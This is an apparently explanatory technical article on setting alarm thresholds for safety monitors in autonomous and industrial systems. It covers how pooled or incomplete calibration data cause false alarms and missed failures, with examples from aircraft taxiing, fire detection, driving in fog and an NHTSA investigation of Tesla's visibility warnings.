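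The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting of $\delta$. The false-alarm rate was close to zero even with a total tolerance of 5%. In a demonstration with a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Without the monitor, it would have left the runway in over 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped. The remaining stops were unnecessary in hindsight, although some may have followed real but harmless perception faults.

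Only about 33 of the 100 calibration runs behind these results would have had degraded vision, and the mildest cases may not have caused a fault. About 33 failures are enough for a 5% limit, but the threshold would then be the lowest recorded failure score. They are far too few for a 1% limit.

A threshold that low could easily have caused many false alarms, so the near-zero rate is mainly evidence that the score is good. The test also favoured the autoencoder, because about two-thirds of the runs were in clear conditions like those it was trained on. Harmless but unfamiliar conditions would have been a harder test.

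The bound on leaving the runway is conservative in another way, because it is calculated as if every run contained a fault. If only a third do, a 10% miss rate leaves an undetected fault in about 3% of all runs.

### Reusing failures and warning earlier

The 2023 methods use recorded failures only to set the threshold, so engineers must already have a good score. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) improves on this by using the same failures to build the score and to calibrate it. A person watches recordings of a robot, often simulated, and stops each one when it first becomes unsafe. The monitor stores the robot's state at that moment and, in operation, raises an alarm when the robot comes too close to any stored state.

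To set the distance within which it raises an alarm, the method measures how far each stored state is from its nearest neighbour among the others and takes a high quantile of these distances. Reusing data this way would normally make the threshold unreliable, but Feldman and colleagues prove that the limit on misses still holds for this kind of score. They designed the method for very small samples, such as 25 failures. However, a new kind of failure may lie far from every stored state and trigger no alarm. An unfamiliarity score such as the autoencoder's has a better chance of catching it.

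An alarm at the first unsafe moment can also come too late for a human to act. To allow for this, the person labelling the runs can stop them when a collision looks imminent, or engineers can store the state from slightly before each failure. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) used the second method for test pilots flying aircraft whose handling is partly unknown. They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, and counted a flight as unsafe once its sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity.

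The researchers calibrated on 50 unsafe flights, using readings from 0.25 seconds before each failure. A simple model predicted the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, and the score compared the distances from this prediction to the nearest unsafe and safe examples. They repeated the calibration with ten datasets and tested on 500 flights. The share of unsafe flights that had no alarm at least 0.25 seconds before failure stayed within the limit, though a 0.25-second warning gives a pilot very little time to react.

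The method caused fewer false alarms than every alternative except using the predicted sideways acceleration itself as the score. That option is available only when engineers can write down what makes a flight unsafe, but its performance suggests that they should use such knowledge when they have it.

### Guaranteeing detection of a defined event

Some monitors must recognise an event for as long as it lasts, such as a car being in a forbidden zone. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* defines an event by a reference picture. A neural network converts this picture and the current one into lists of numbers, and the monitor detects the event when the distance between the two lists is below a threshold.

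To calibrate this distance, the researchers mark every frame in which the event occurs. For each run, they keep only the largest distance among those frames, which belongs to the frame that is hardest to recognise. They then apply the rank rule to these numbers to set a limit. With a 10% error level, the monitor will detect every frame of the event in at least 90% of new runs, if runs are exchangeable. This guarantee is stronger than one for catching only the first bad moment, but it requires labels for all frames.

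The study compared this limit with one chosen to balance missed frames against false detections. In a simulated driving task, the share of event frames detected rose from 83% to 93% for reaching a goal, but the share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. The share of event frames detected fell from 94% to 92% for entering the zone around an obstacle, which is closer to a safety failure. It also fell for a simulated robot arm, from 99.9% to 88.3% for grasping an object and from 100% to 91.6% for placing it.

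A guaranteed limit can therefore be less cautious than a balanced threshold. The method allows a missed frame in up to a tenth of runs, and it can reach that rate even when a balanced threshold would miss almost nothing. Engineers who want fewer misses need a lower error level, which requires more recorded events.

### Using both nominal runs and failures

Engineers with recordings of both nominal runs and failures can calculate two thresholds. They use the nominal runs to find the lowest threshold that meets the false-alarm limit, and the failures to find the highest threshold that meets the miss limit. If the first is no higher than the second, either threshold or any value between them meets both limits. For the ten taxi runs, with a limit of one in six on each error, the threshold must be at least 58 to meet the false-alarm limit but below 35 to meet the miss limit. No threshold meets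 both, so the engineers need a better score or looser limits.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites and sometimes fails because something blocks the view or the angle is poor. The researchers trained one video-prediction model on successful inspections and another on failed ones. They used each model's prediction error as a score and set a separate threshold for each score from 45 successful and 37 failed inspections.

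The monitor classifies a video as a known failure if only the success model flags it as unusual, as a success if only the failure model does, and as an anomaly, such as glare or blur, if both do. With both thresholds at the 90% quantile, it correctly classified about 91% of successes, 92% of known failures and 91% of anomalies.

Raising both thresholds to the 95% quantile reduced these figures to 76%, 89% and 77%, probably because more videos then fell below both thresholds, where the classification rule provides no label. The failure threshold controls how many known failures score as unfamiliar under the failure model, but it doesn't limit how many look like successes, so it doesn't bound the miss rate. Ho and colleagues claim no formal guarantee because they cannot assume that calibration and test videos are exchangeable.

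The success model alone flagged every anomaly that the failure model flagged. The recorded failures were useful mainly for choosing a response. After a known failure, the robot notes the gauge and returns to it at the end of its round. When its view is distant and blurry, it zooms in and tries again.

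## How the mix of conditions moves the threshold

Calibration sets usually cover several conditions, and engineers often pool all the scores to compute a single threshold. That threshold is a quantile of a mixture, so it depends on each condition's share of the set. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the nominal examples comes from fog and the rest from clear weather. In a large set, the threshold $q$ solves

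$$\pi\, r_{\text{fog}}(q)+(1-\pi)\, r_{\text{clear}}(q)=\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate, and $r_{\text{fog}}(q)$ and $r_{\text{clear}}(q)$ are the shares of harmless foggy and clear-weather inputs that score above $q$. The equation fixes the weighted average of the two rates but neither rate on its own.

### Fog and clear weather

Suppose scores for harmless inputs in clear weather follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Scores for harmless inputs in fog follow N(3,1), because the scoring model was trained on little fog data. Scores for faults in clear weather follow N(3.5,1). The target false-alarm rate is 5%.

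| Share of fog in the set | Threshold | False alarms in clear weather | False alarms in fog | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 5% | 91% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.73 | 4.1% | 90% | 96% |
| 5% | 2.26 | 1.2% | 77% | 89% |
| 10% | 3.03 | 0.1% | 49% | 68% |
| 20% | 3.68 | 0.01% | 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 4.28 | under 0.01% | 10% | 22% |

In the 5% row, a set of 1,000 harmless examples has 950 clear ones and 50 foggy ones. About 47 of the clear examples and 46 of the foggy ones score above 1.64, but the target allows only 50 false alarms in total. The threshold has to rise to 2.26, where about 11 clear examples and 39 foggy ones still score above it, so the foggy examples cause more than three-quarters of the false alarms.

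The threshold depends heavily on whether fog's share of the set is above or below the target rate. With 3% fog, a 5% target allows alarms on every foggy input and on another 2% of all inputs. With 20% fog, alarms on every foggy input would exceed the target, so the threshold must rise into the range of the foggy scores. Clear weather then causes almost no false alarms, and the false alarm rate in fog is close to $\alpha/\pi$, which is 25% for a 20% share and 10% for a 50% share.

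Suppose that 5% of harmless inputs in service are foggy. With a threshold from a set without fog, the monitor raises an alarm on 91% of these foggy inputs, and the overall false-alarm rate is $0.95\times 5\%+0.05\times 91\%$, or 9.3%, nearly twice the target. A threshold from a set that is half fog lowers the rate to 0.5%, but the monitor then misses 78% of the clear-weather faults, which the false-alarm rate alone does not show.

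An engineer who most wants to avoid misses can use a set with the correct 5% of fog and choose a false-alarm target of 9.3%, which gives a threshold that catches 97% of the faults. Leaving fog out of the set and choosing a target of 5% gives the same threshold, but the engineer would then expect a false-alarm rate of 5% when the actual rate is 9.3%.

Even with the correct mix, 77% of harmless foggy inputs trigger alarms. Their scores overlap so much with those of clear-weather faults that a fault outscores a harmless foggy input only about 64% of the time, and changing the mix cannot reduce that overlap.

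### One average and several rates

Subtracting the target from the fog rate in the mixture equation gives

$$r_{\text{fog}}(q)-\alpha=(1-\pi)\,\bigl[r_{\text{fog}}(q)-r_{\text{clear}}(q)\bigr].$$

In the 5% row, the left side is 77.2 − 5 = 72.2 percentage points, and the right side is 0.95 times the 76-point gap between the two rates, which is also 72.2. A condition's rate exceeds the target by more when its share is small and when its scores lie far from the rest.

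*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) proves an equivalent identity for image classifiers that return a set of possible labels. The set omits the true label when that label's score exceeds a threshold, and this omission corresponds to a false alarm. The paper tests classifiers on bird photographs in which waterbirds nearly always appear over water. With one pooled threshold and a target of 90%, one classifier's sets contained the true label for 89% of all test images, but for only 51% of waterbirds on land.

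Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the calibration set, and the target allowed errors on 10% of images, so the classifier could have failed on every one of them and still met its overall target. A group that makes up a large share of the calibration set can also miss the target. In a second dataset of celebrity portraits, the group with the worst results made up 47.5% of the calibration set but still missed the target because its scores differed from those of the other groups. For two of the four image models tested on that dataset, the groups' scores nearly coincided, so pooling them did little harm.

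*SimplexUQ* (2026) concludes that a pooled threshold can meet its target exactly and still be too strict for one group and too lenient for another. This happens whenever the groups' rates differ, because the pooled rate is an average that falls between them.

The average false-alarm rate also holds only if the mix of conditions in service stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, recommend pooled calibration only when the mixture of conditions is stable. If engineers calibrate with 5% fog and a bad winter raises fog's share to 20%, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 16%, even though the scores within each condition have not changed.

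Their study varied software settings. They gave eight language models multiple-choice questions and changed the precision of each model's stored numbers and its temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the predicted probabilities. When the models ran under one fixed setting, calibrating under that same setting produced answer sets that contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. Calibrating under other settings reduced this to 63.9% on average. The questions and trained models stayed the same throughout, so a calibration set should represent these settings too.

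### Machines that run at several speeds

Pooling data from different operating conditions can also hide faults. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that predicts one sensor's readings from a machine's other sensors and uses the prediction error as its score. In tests on an electric motor at 14 speeds, a faulty recording scored higher than a healthy one at the same speed between 86% and 100% of the time, depending on the speed. Pooling the speeds lowered this figure to 68%.

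The drop occurs because healthy recordings at some speeds score higher than faulty recordings at others. If a calibration set contains many recordings from the high-scoring speeds, the threshold rises and faults at lower-scoring speeds go undetected. Faults in clear weather can be missed in the same way because they score below the foggy recordings. Background noise also varied in the motor test, so speed may not explain the whole drop, but a test bench with three loads showed a similar pattern. A detector trained without the middle load ranked faulty recordings above healthy ones at least 95% of the time at each load, but 90% of the time overall. Jensen and colleagues conclude that a single threshold is impractical for such scores and let the threshold vary with the operating condition.

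*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) tests for the same effect in a simulated chemical plant that makes three product mixes. One monitor used pooled normal data from all three mixes, with its threshold set at the 95% quantile of its scores. When the plant switched from one particular mix to another without notice, it flagged only two of nine runs. Separate monitors for each mix flagged all nine.

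This is weaker evidence about thresholds than it seems, because Islam and Carden pooled the data that trained the scoring model as well as the data that set the threshold, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The pooled monitor was also trained to treat all three mixes as normal, and it received no information about which one the plant was supposed to be making. The separate monitors had a smaller advantage on ordinary faults, ranking a faulty sample above a normal one 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the pooled monitor.

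### Pooled failures: fire, smoke and traffic

Thresholds set from recorded failures have the same weakness, except that it causes missed failures rather than false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) used two public detectors that mark possible fire and smoke in camera images and give each marked region a confidence. In the simplest version, the system raises an alarm if the highest confidence in an image reaches the threshold.

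Sandireddy split 4,306 labelled images into random halves 200 times. Each time, he or she set the threshold using the images with fire or smoke in one half, then tested it on the other half. The study covered both detectors, three ways of computing the image score, and limits of 10%, 5% and 1% on missed images. In all 18 combinations, the average miss rate was at or just below its limit.

The overall rate hid differences between kinds of image, because higher detection rates on easy images offset lower rates on hard ones. With the simplest score and a 5% limit, the detectors caught over 99% of images that showed both fire and smoke, and 95.4% and 98.1% of those with fire alone. They caught only 91.8% and 91.4% of images with smoke alone. An early warning system most needs to catch fires that begin with smoke and no visible flame, and at a site where fires usually begin this way, the miss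 rate would be nearer 8% than 5%.

A stricter overall limit would catch more smoke but cause many more false alarms, which rose from 1.2–3.0% of harmless images with the 5% limit to 6.7–21.9% with the 1% limit. Some missed images scored zero because the detector had marked nothing in them, so no useful threshold could catch them. The study used single images from one dataset. A video system might catch smoke that is too faint to detect in any one frame.

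Fog causes a similar shortfall in driving cameras. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calibrated the confidence threshold of a program that finds vehicles and people in camera pictures so that it would miss at most 20% of these objects. With a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand, the program missed 25.1% in fog and exceeded the 20% limit there in 98% of 200 random splits. Fog was common in the dataset, accounting for 256 of the 889 pictures with clean labels.

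Taylor and colleagues also calibrated on clear days alone, using a second dataset, and the program missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. To bring night-time misses back to 20%, they had to accept 43 to 117 false detections per picture. Adding night pictures to a pooled set would lower the shared threshold, which would also cause more false detections by day.

### What one more example does to the threshold

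A condition's share of the set matters only through the scores it brings. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, describes this with an influence function, which measures how a quantity responds when a small amount of new data enters a distribution. If engineers replace a small share $\varepsilon$ of the calibration set with examples that score $x$, the threshold $q$ changes by about

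$$+\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\alpha}{f(q)}\ \text{ if } x>q, \qquad -\varepsilon\,\frac{\alpha}{f(q)}\ \text{ if } x<q,$$

where $f(q)$ is the density of scores at the threshold. With a 5% target, an example above the threshold raises it 19 times as much as an example below lowers it. How far above makes no difference to this approximation, so a score of 400 has the same effect as a score of 4.

In the fog example, the density at 1.64 is 0.103, and the formula predicts that 1% fog will raise the threshold to 1.73, which matches the table. For 5% fog it predicts 2.06, which is too low because scores become sparser above the old threshold, so the threshold has to move further to pass the same number of them. For larger additions, the new threshold therefore also depends on the scores just above the old one.

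A condition that looks unusual to a person may hardly affect the threshold. If harmless drizzle with N(1,1) scores replaces fog as the 5% share, the threshold rises only to 1.74. If drizzle has the same score distribution as clear weather, the threshold doesn't move.

Adding many easy examples to a calibration set can make the monitor worse at its intended task. Suppose the set is doubled by adding examples of a parked aircraft, with scores around −2, so that they make up half of it. The threshold then falls from 1.64 to about 1.28, and the false alarm rate in clear weather doubles to 10%.

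Faults mislabelled as normal in the calibration set raise the threshold, as surplus fog does. Bashari and colleagues point out that a good scoring model gives faults high scores. Improving the model can therefore make each mislabelled fault more likely to score above the threshold.

### Recession forecasts

*Reaching the Tail* (Aadithiyan, 2026), an economics study, tests whether the number of rare cases or their scores matters more. It forecasts the probability of a US recession up to six months ahead and puts a range around each forecast. The 90% quantile of past forecast errors sets the width of the range, with adjustments as new outcomes arrive. The errors correspond to anomaly scores, and an outcome outside the range corresponds to a false alarm.

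Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the forecast range, jumped when the calibration period grew from 20% to 25% of the training data, which seemed to show that calibration required a minimum number of recession months. But longer periods contained more months of every kind, so Aadithiyan fixed the size at 254 months and varied only the number of recession months. Raising that number from 0 to 16 increased coverage of forecasts six months ahead from 62.7% to 67.8%, against a target of 90%. These percentages fit 59 scored months, so the number inside the range would have risen by three, from 37 to 40. The first four recession months had no effect, and coverage of forecasts one and three months ahead didn't change.

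Aadithiyan then drew 200 random calibration sets of 254 months and measured the spread between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the errors in each. At six months, this spread explained 85% of the variance in coverage, while the number of recession months explained 2%. Recession data from the euro area and four other countries gave the same ranking, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 for spread and between 0.02 and 0.23 for the number of recession months.

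Part of the contrast comes from how the comparison is set up. The errors are absolute values, so their spread depends mostly on the 95% quantile, which lies close to the 90% quantile that sets the range. A higher 90% quantile produces wider ranges, which cover more outcomes. Random draws of equal size also contain similar numbers of recession months, so the count varies too little to explain much. Still, the result agrees with the influence function. A recession month that the model forecast well adds a small error, which does not widen the range.

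Choosing the 254 months with the greatest spread raised six-month coverage from 67.8% to 81.4%, but the ranges grew from 10.6 to 32.6 percentage points wide. Filling half a calibration set with fog has a similar effect, since it reduces false alarms but sets a threshold that catches less real trouble. Most of the chosen months were recession months, so this test doesn't separate the effect of spread from that of rarity. Calibrating recessions and expansions separately lowered coverage to 61.0%, because the large errors from recessions no longer widened the ranges for expansion months.

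The sample is too small to establish the size of these effects. Only two of the 65 test months were recession months, and the calibration errors came from months the model had trained on, which tends to make them too small. When Aadithiyan recomputed the errors from forecasts of months outside the training data, coverage was about 85% with the ordinary calibration set and 97% with the set chosen for spread. The gain was similar, but the uncertainty ranges for both figures included the 90% target, so the ordinary set may have been adequate.

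## When rare failures are missing

A failure can influence a threshold only if it appears in the calibration set, and even a large set can lack the rare ones. If a kind of failure occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs contain no example of it is

$$P(\text{absent})=(1-p)^n.$$

For a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, this chance is 37% with 1,000 runs and 5% with 3,000.

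Most systems can fail in many rare ways, so some of these failures will almost certainly be missing from the calibration set. If 50 different failures each occur once in a thousand runs, a set of 1,000 runs lacks about 18 of them on average, and a set of 3,000 runs still lacks two or three.

### What zero recorded cases can show

Engineers can turn the calculation around to find out how common an unrecorded failure might be. If $n$ runs contain no case, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)\approx -3$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$, the answer is

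$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a lens that hasn't misted in 100 taxi runs could still mist in up to 3% of runs. An airline that makes 200 such runs a day could then face up to six misted lenses a day.

Here too, $n$ counts independent runs, so 20 runs support a limit of only about 14%, however many pictures they contain. The rule also assumes that future runs come from the same mix as the recorded ones. If the engineers recorded every run in June, they cannot use the absence of snow faults to predict how often those faults will occur in January, however many runs they have.

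Another method estimates the share of future failures that will be of any kind missing from the set. Alan Turing devised it, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Engineers divide the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the total number of recorded failures. If 60 failures include three kinds with a single case each, about 3/60, or 5%, of future failures will be of a missing kind. The result depends on how finely the engineers sort failures into kinds, so it is only a rough guide.

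Engineers can learn from a single recorded case that a failure exists, but they learn little about the score the monitor usually gives it. To limit misses of that kind of failure to 5%, they need at least 19 cases. If the failure occurs once in a thousand runs, they would need to record 19,000 runs on average to get 19 cases, or about 27,000 to have a 95% chance of getting that many.

### Unmeasured misses

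Missing failures can make a monitor's test results look too good, even though they don't change a threshold computed from nominal runs. With the threshold at 58, the highest of the five nominal taxi scores, the monitor misses two of the five failures, those that scored 35 and 52, so its miss rate is 40%. If the recordings lack the misted lens, which scored 35, the measured miss rate drops to one in four, or 25%.

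In general, if the missing kind makes up a share $w$ of the failures in service, the true miss rate is

$$(1-w)\,m_{\text{recorded}}+w\,m_{\text{missing}},$$

where the two $m$ terms are the miss rates for recorded and missing kinds. A test measures only $m_{\text{recorded}}$. If that is 5%, and the monitor never catches a missing kind that makes up a tenth of failures, the true rate is 14.5%.

### Thresholds set too high

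A missing failure does change the threshold when engineers compute the threshold from recorded failures. Suppose, as in the fog example, that scores follow N(0,1) for harmless inputs in clear weather and N(3.5,1) for recorded faults. A threshold of 1.86 then misses 5% of the recorded faults and causes false alarms on 3.2% of these harmless inputs.

Now suppose that a tenth of the faults in service are of a kind missing from the set. Scores for this kind also have a standard deviation of 1, but their mean can differ. The last column shows what the false-alarm rate would have been if the engineers had recorded this kind in its correct proportion and kept the overall miss rate at 5%.

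| Mean score of the missing kind | Misses of that kind | Misses overall | False alarms had it been recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| 3.5 | 5% | 5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 44% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 80% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 0 | 97% | 14.2% | 50% |

Leaving out a kind of fault does almost no harm if it scores higher than the rest, but leaving out one with a mean score of 2 raises the overall miss rate from 5% to 8.9%. If the engineers had recorded that kind, the threshold would have dropped to 1.48 and false alarms would have roughly doubled. The monitor would still miss 30% of those faults, because the 5% limit applies only to the average over all faults.

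Engineers are also most likely to overlook low-scoring failures. If they collect failures by reviewing past alarms, they miss every failure that didn't trigger one. The monitor then misses more failures each time they recalibrate it this way. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of failures, and engineers later recompute it to catch 95% of the failures that triggered an alarm. The new threshold catches only $0.95^2$, or about 90%, of all failures. After another round it catches 86%, even though each threshold misses only 5% of the failures in its calibration set. Engineers can avoid this by finding failures through a source that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as accident reports or a ground-truth supervisor.

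### What is left of the guarantee

Sinha and colleagues proved a bound on missed faults that is the sum of the chosen tolerance $\delta$, a rounding error that depends on the number of recorded failures, and the distance between the faults in calibration and those in service. With $\delta=5\%$ and 49 recorded failures, the first two terms add up to 5% + 1/50, or 7%.

Suppose the recordings could never have included a kind of fault that makes up a tenth of those in service, while the other nine-tenths match the recordings. If $P$ describes the recorded faults and $Q$ the missing kind, then faults in service follow $P'=0.9P+0.1Q$, and

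$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P')=0.1\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le 0.1.$$

The bound therefore rises from 7% to 17%. The distance is 0.1 only if the missing kind of fault never produces the same combination of aircraft state, estimate and score as a recorded fault. If the two overlap, the distance is smaller, but engineers can't measure the overlap without recordings of the missing kind.

For the missing kind alone, the distance can be as large as 1, in which case the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee. This is consistent with the overall figure, since a monitor that misses 7% of familiar faults and every fault of the missing kind has an overall miss rate of $0.9\times 7\%+10\%$, or 16.3%.

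Recording 999 of the familiar faults instead of 49 only lowers the bound from 17% to 15.1%. A smaller $\delta$ lowers it further but causes more false alarms. Even then, the bound can't fall below 10% as long as the engineers have to assume that the missing kind of fault has nothing in common with the others.

The extra 10 points apply only when the recording process excludes the missing kind of fault. If the process could have recorded that kind but missed it by chance, $P$ already includes it, the distance is zero, and the 7% bound still holds as an average over all the sets the engineers might have collected. A common kind is unlikely to be missed by chance. One that makes up a tenth of faults is absent from 49 random faults only 0.6% of the time, so its absence points to a problem with the recording process, such as the season, the location or a simulator that doesn't reproduce the effect.

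A type of fault that makes up 1% of all faults will be absent from a random sample of 49 faults 61% of the time. If a monitor misses every fault of this type, its overall miss rate rises by at most one percentage point, but that may still be unacceptable if these faults cause the worst accidents.

Sinha and colleagues suggest running calibration trials whenever a system moves to a setting its designers know is different, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe. This addresses foreseeable differences, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody can anticipate every way unfamiliar inputs will make a system fail.

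### Failures that the score doesn't register

In the last row of the table, the missing faults have the same scores as harmless inputs. Any threshold therefore flags the same share of both, so catching half of these faults means raising false alarms on half of all harmless inputs. Recording such faults would reveal the problem, but fixing it would require a score that separates them from harmless inputs.

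A score can respond weakly even to a failure that its designers included in training. Tao, Jin and colleagues (*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, 2026) built a simulated car that steers using a camera and a laser scanner. Neural networks estimate how unreliable each part of each input is, and the car gives less weight to the unreliable parts. To train the networks, the researchers injected 13 kinds of fault, including blackouts, mud on the lens, motion blur and blocked laser beams. Each fault came with a map that rated the damage at every point from 0 to 1.

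They then tested each fault at the upper end of its severity range. Twelve of the 13 raised the average unreliability score to at least 3.2 times its normal level, and a complete loss of the camera signal raised it to 37.5 times. A colour shift, like that caused by a faulty white balance, raised it to only 1.1 times, and the weight given to the camera didn't change.

Tao and colleagues suggest that their network is relatively insensitive to colour shifts. The damage ratings probably contributed too, because training set lower target scores for faults rated as mild. The target was $e^{\alpha M}$ times the normal score, where $M$ is the rated damage and $\alpha$ is 3 for the part of the camera network that labels objects. For a destroyed point, the target was therefore about 20 times the normal score. The tested colour shifts had an average damage rating of 11%, so if the damage was spread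 evenly over the picture, their target was only about 1.4 times the normal score.

The researchers set no alarm threshold on this score. A threshold low enough to catch the colour shift would have to be within about 10% of the normal average, where ordinary variation between pictures would probably trigger many false alarms. It is also unclear whether a monitor should catch this fault. If the network does not use colour, the shift may not affect its driving, and Tao and colleagues say that finding out would require separate driving tests for each fault.

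The same study offers some evidence that a score can respond to damage it wasn't trained on. The researchers masked parts of the inputs at random or with ellipses, neither of which exactly matched any of the 13 training faults. With about half of both inputs masked, the median error in the planned path was about 0.3 metres when the car used the reliability weights and 1.3 metres when it didn't. This is an easier test than a new kind of failure, because the training faults also included blocked and missing regions.

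The reliability weights only compare the two sensors, so they cannot show that both are failing. As damage to both inputs grew, the car gave the camera more weight because the laser scanner's unreliability score rose faster. The car therefore also needs its separate estimate of overall uncertainty.

Physicists face a similar problem when they search for rare particles. Pagano (2026), in *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches*, calls a failure silent when a reported range misses the true value more often than it should, but a test of the model's fit to the data raises alarms at close to its normal false-alarm rate. For example, if a detector loses a fixed share of its signals without anyone noticing, its event count looks the same as a healthy detector's count of a weaker signal, so no check on the count alone can reveal the loss.

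For each suspected error, Pagano calculates how far it would shift the result, in standard errors, and how much visible mismatch it would leave in the data. An error is dangerous when it causes a large shift but little mismatch. According to Pagano's approximation, an error that lowers the estimate by one standard error reduces the coverage of a 95% upper limit to about 74%. If the error leaves no visible mismatch, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm only about 5% of the time. Calibrating with a simulator doesn't help if the simulator contains the same error.

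The taxiing aircraft could have an equivalent fault. If somebody knocked its camera slightly to one side, each picture would look like an ordinary clear morning seen from another position on the runway. The autoencoder would probably rebuild it well, so the anomaly score would stay low even though the centre-line estimate was wrong. Pagano's remedy is to include the suspected error in the model and limit its size with an independent measurement, which makes the result more reliable but less precise. The aircraft would also need a second source of position, such as satellite navigation, to detect the fault.

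### Tesla's visibility warnings

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. The investigation concerns a monitor that warned drivers too late or not at all. Tesla added this monitor, meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver, when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021.

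NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes that involved glare, fog or airborne dust, including one fatal crash. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the monitor failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

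Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. The other six would presumably have happened the same way. When NHTSA extended the investigation in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

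The list of nine crashes may be incomplete. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying and analysing such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The same limitations could make a calibration set incomplete, because engineers can only include failures they can find in their records. The nine crashes also don't give a miss rate, which would require knowing how often the monitor should have raised an alarm and how often it did.

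The documents don't describe how Tesla set the monitor's thresholds, and NHTSA describes the conditions as common rather than rare. The case shows what can happen when a monitor doesn't give a warning, but it doesn't prove that calibration was at fault. The score might have responded poorly to glare, the threshold might have been too high, or the software might have delayed the warning.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for information that could distinguish between these explanations. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, it asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in Tesla's training, validation and test data. It also asks for the thresholds, the numbers of correct and incorrect detections, and the time between an obstruction coming into view and the warning. Finally, it asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility,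 and whether these changes caused more misses.

NHTSA is also examining what drivers saw and heard, and wants to know why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. If a driver doesn't notice a timely alarm, the outcome can be the same as if the monitor had missed the failure.

The investigation began in October 2024 with four crash reports and about 2.4 million vehicles. It now covers about 3.2 million, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers to the July questions were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, the investigation appears to still be open, with no recall announced and no public reply from Tesla.

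## When rare but harmless conditions are missing

Leaving a harmless condition out of the calibration set causes false alarms. If engineers record taxi runs only between April and October, the aircraft may brake on the first snow-covered runway even though its position estimate is accurate. Language-model monitors can likewise flag harmless prompts of a kind their designers never collected.

After a false alarm, the aircraft stops and somebody can check whether anything was wrong. Engineers therefore tend to learn that a harmless condition is missing from the calibration set soon after it first occurs, whereas they may not discover a missing failure until it causes an accident. Because the harmless condition is rare, the overall false-alarm rate may barely change.

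### A 1% average with a 100% rate inside it

Suppose a harmless condition fills 1% of operating time and triggers an alarm every time. If the threshold gives 1% false alarms in all other conditions, the overall rate is

$$0.99\times 1\%+0.01\times 100\%=1.99\%.$$

Leaving out a condition that makes up a share $\pi$ of operation can raise the overall rate by at most $\pi$, and the increase will not show up on a test set that also lacks the condition.

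Including a rare but harmless condition in the calibration set in its correct proportion may not help, because a detector can meet a 1% false-alarm target while raising an alarm every time the condition occurs, as long as it raises none at other times.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, an airline with 200 taxi runs a day would have 730 false alarms a year. If they were spread evenly, they would stop two aircraft a day. If they were all caused by fog that lasted whole days, they would stop every aircraft on three or four days a year.

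### The bearing audit

A threshold can miss its target badly even when the later data come from the same machine. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, 2026) re-examined an earlier version of the same study, which compared two ways of scoring bearing vibrations. Each used an encoder, a neural network that turns a short window of vibration into a list of 1,280 numbers. One encoder had supposedly learned from signals in gravitational-wave detectors, and the other had learned from photographs.

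For each of three bearing runs, Sánchez Andreu used 120 records from early in the bearing's life as a reference. The anomaly score was a window's distance from the reference average, adjusted for how the numbers normally vary together. The threshold was the 99.9% quantile of the reference scores, so four of the 3,720 reference windows scored above it. Sánchez Andreu then counted how many of 7,750 other healthy windows also did.

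| Bearing run | False alarms, gravitational-wave encoder | False alarms, photograph encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16.58% | 4.57% |
| 2nd | 0.50% | 2.05% |
| 4th | 0.05% | 3.52% |

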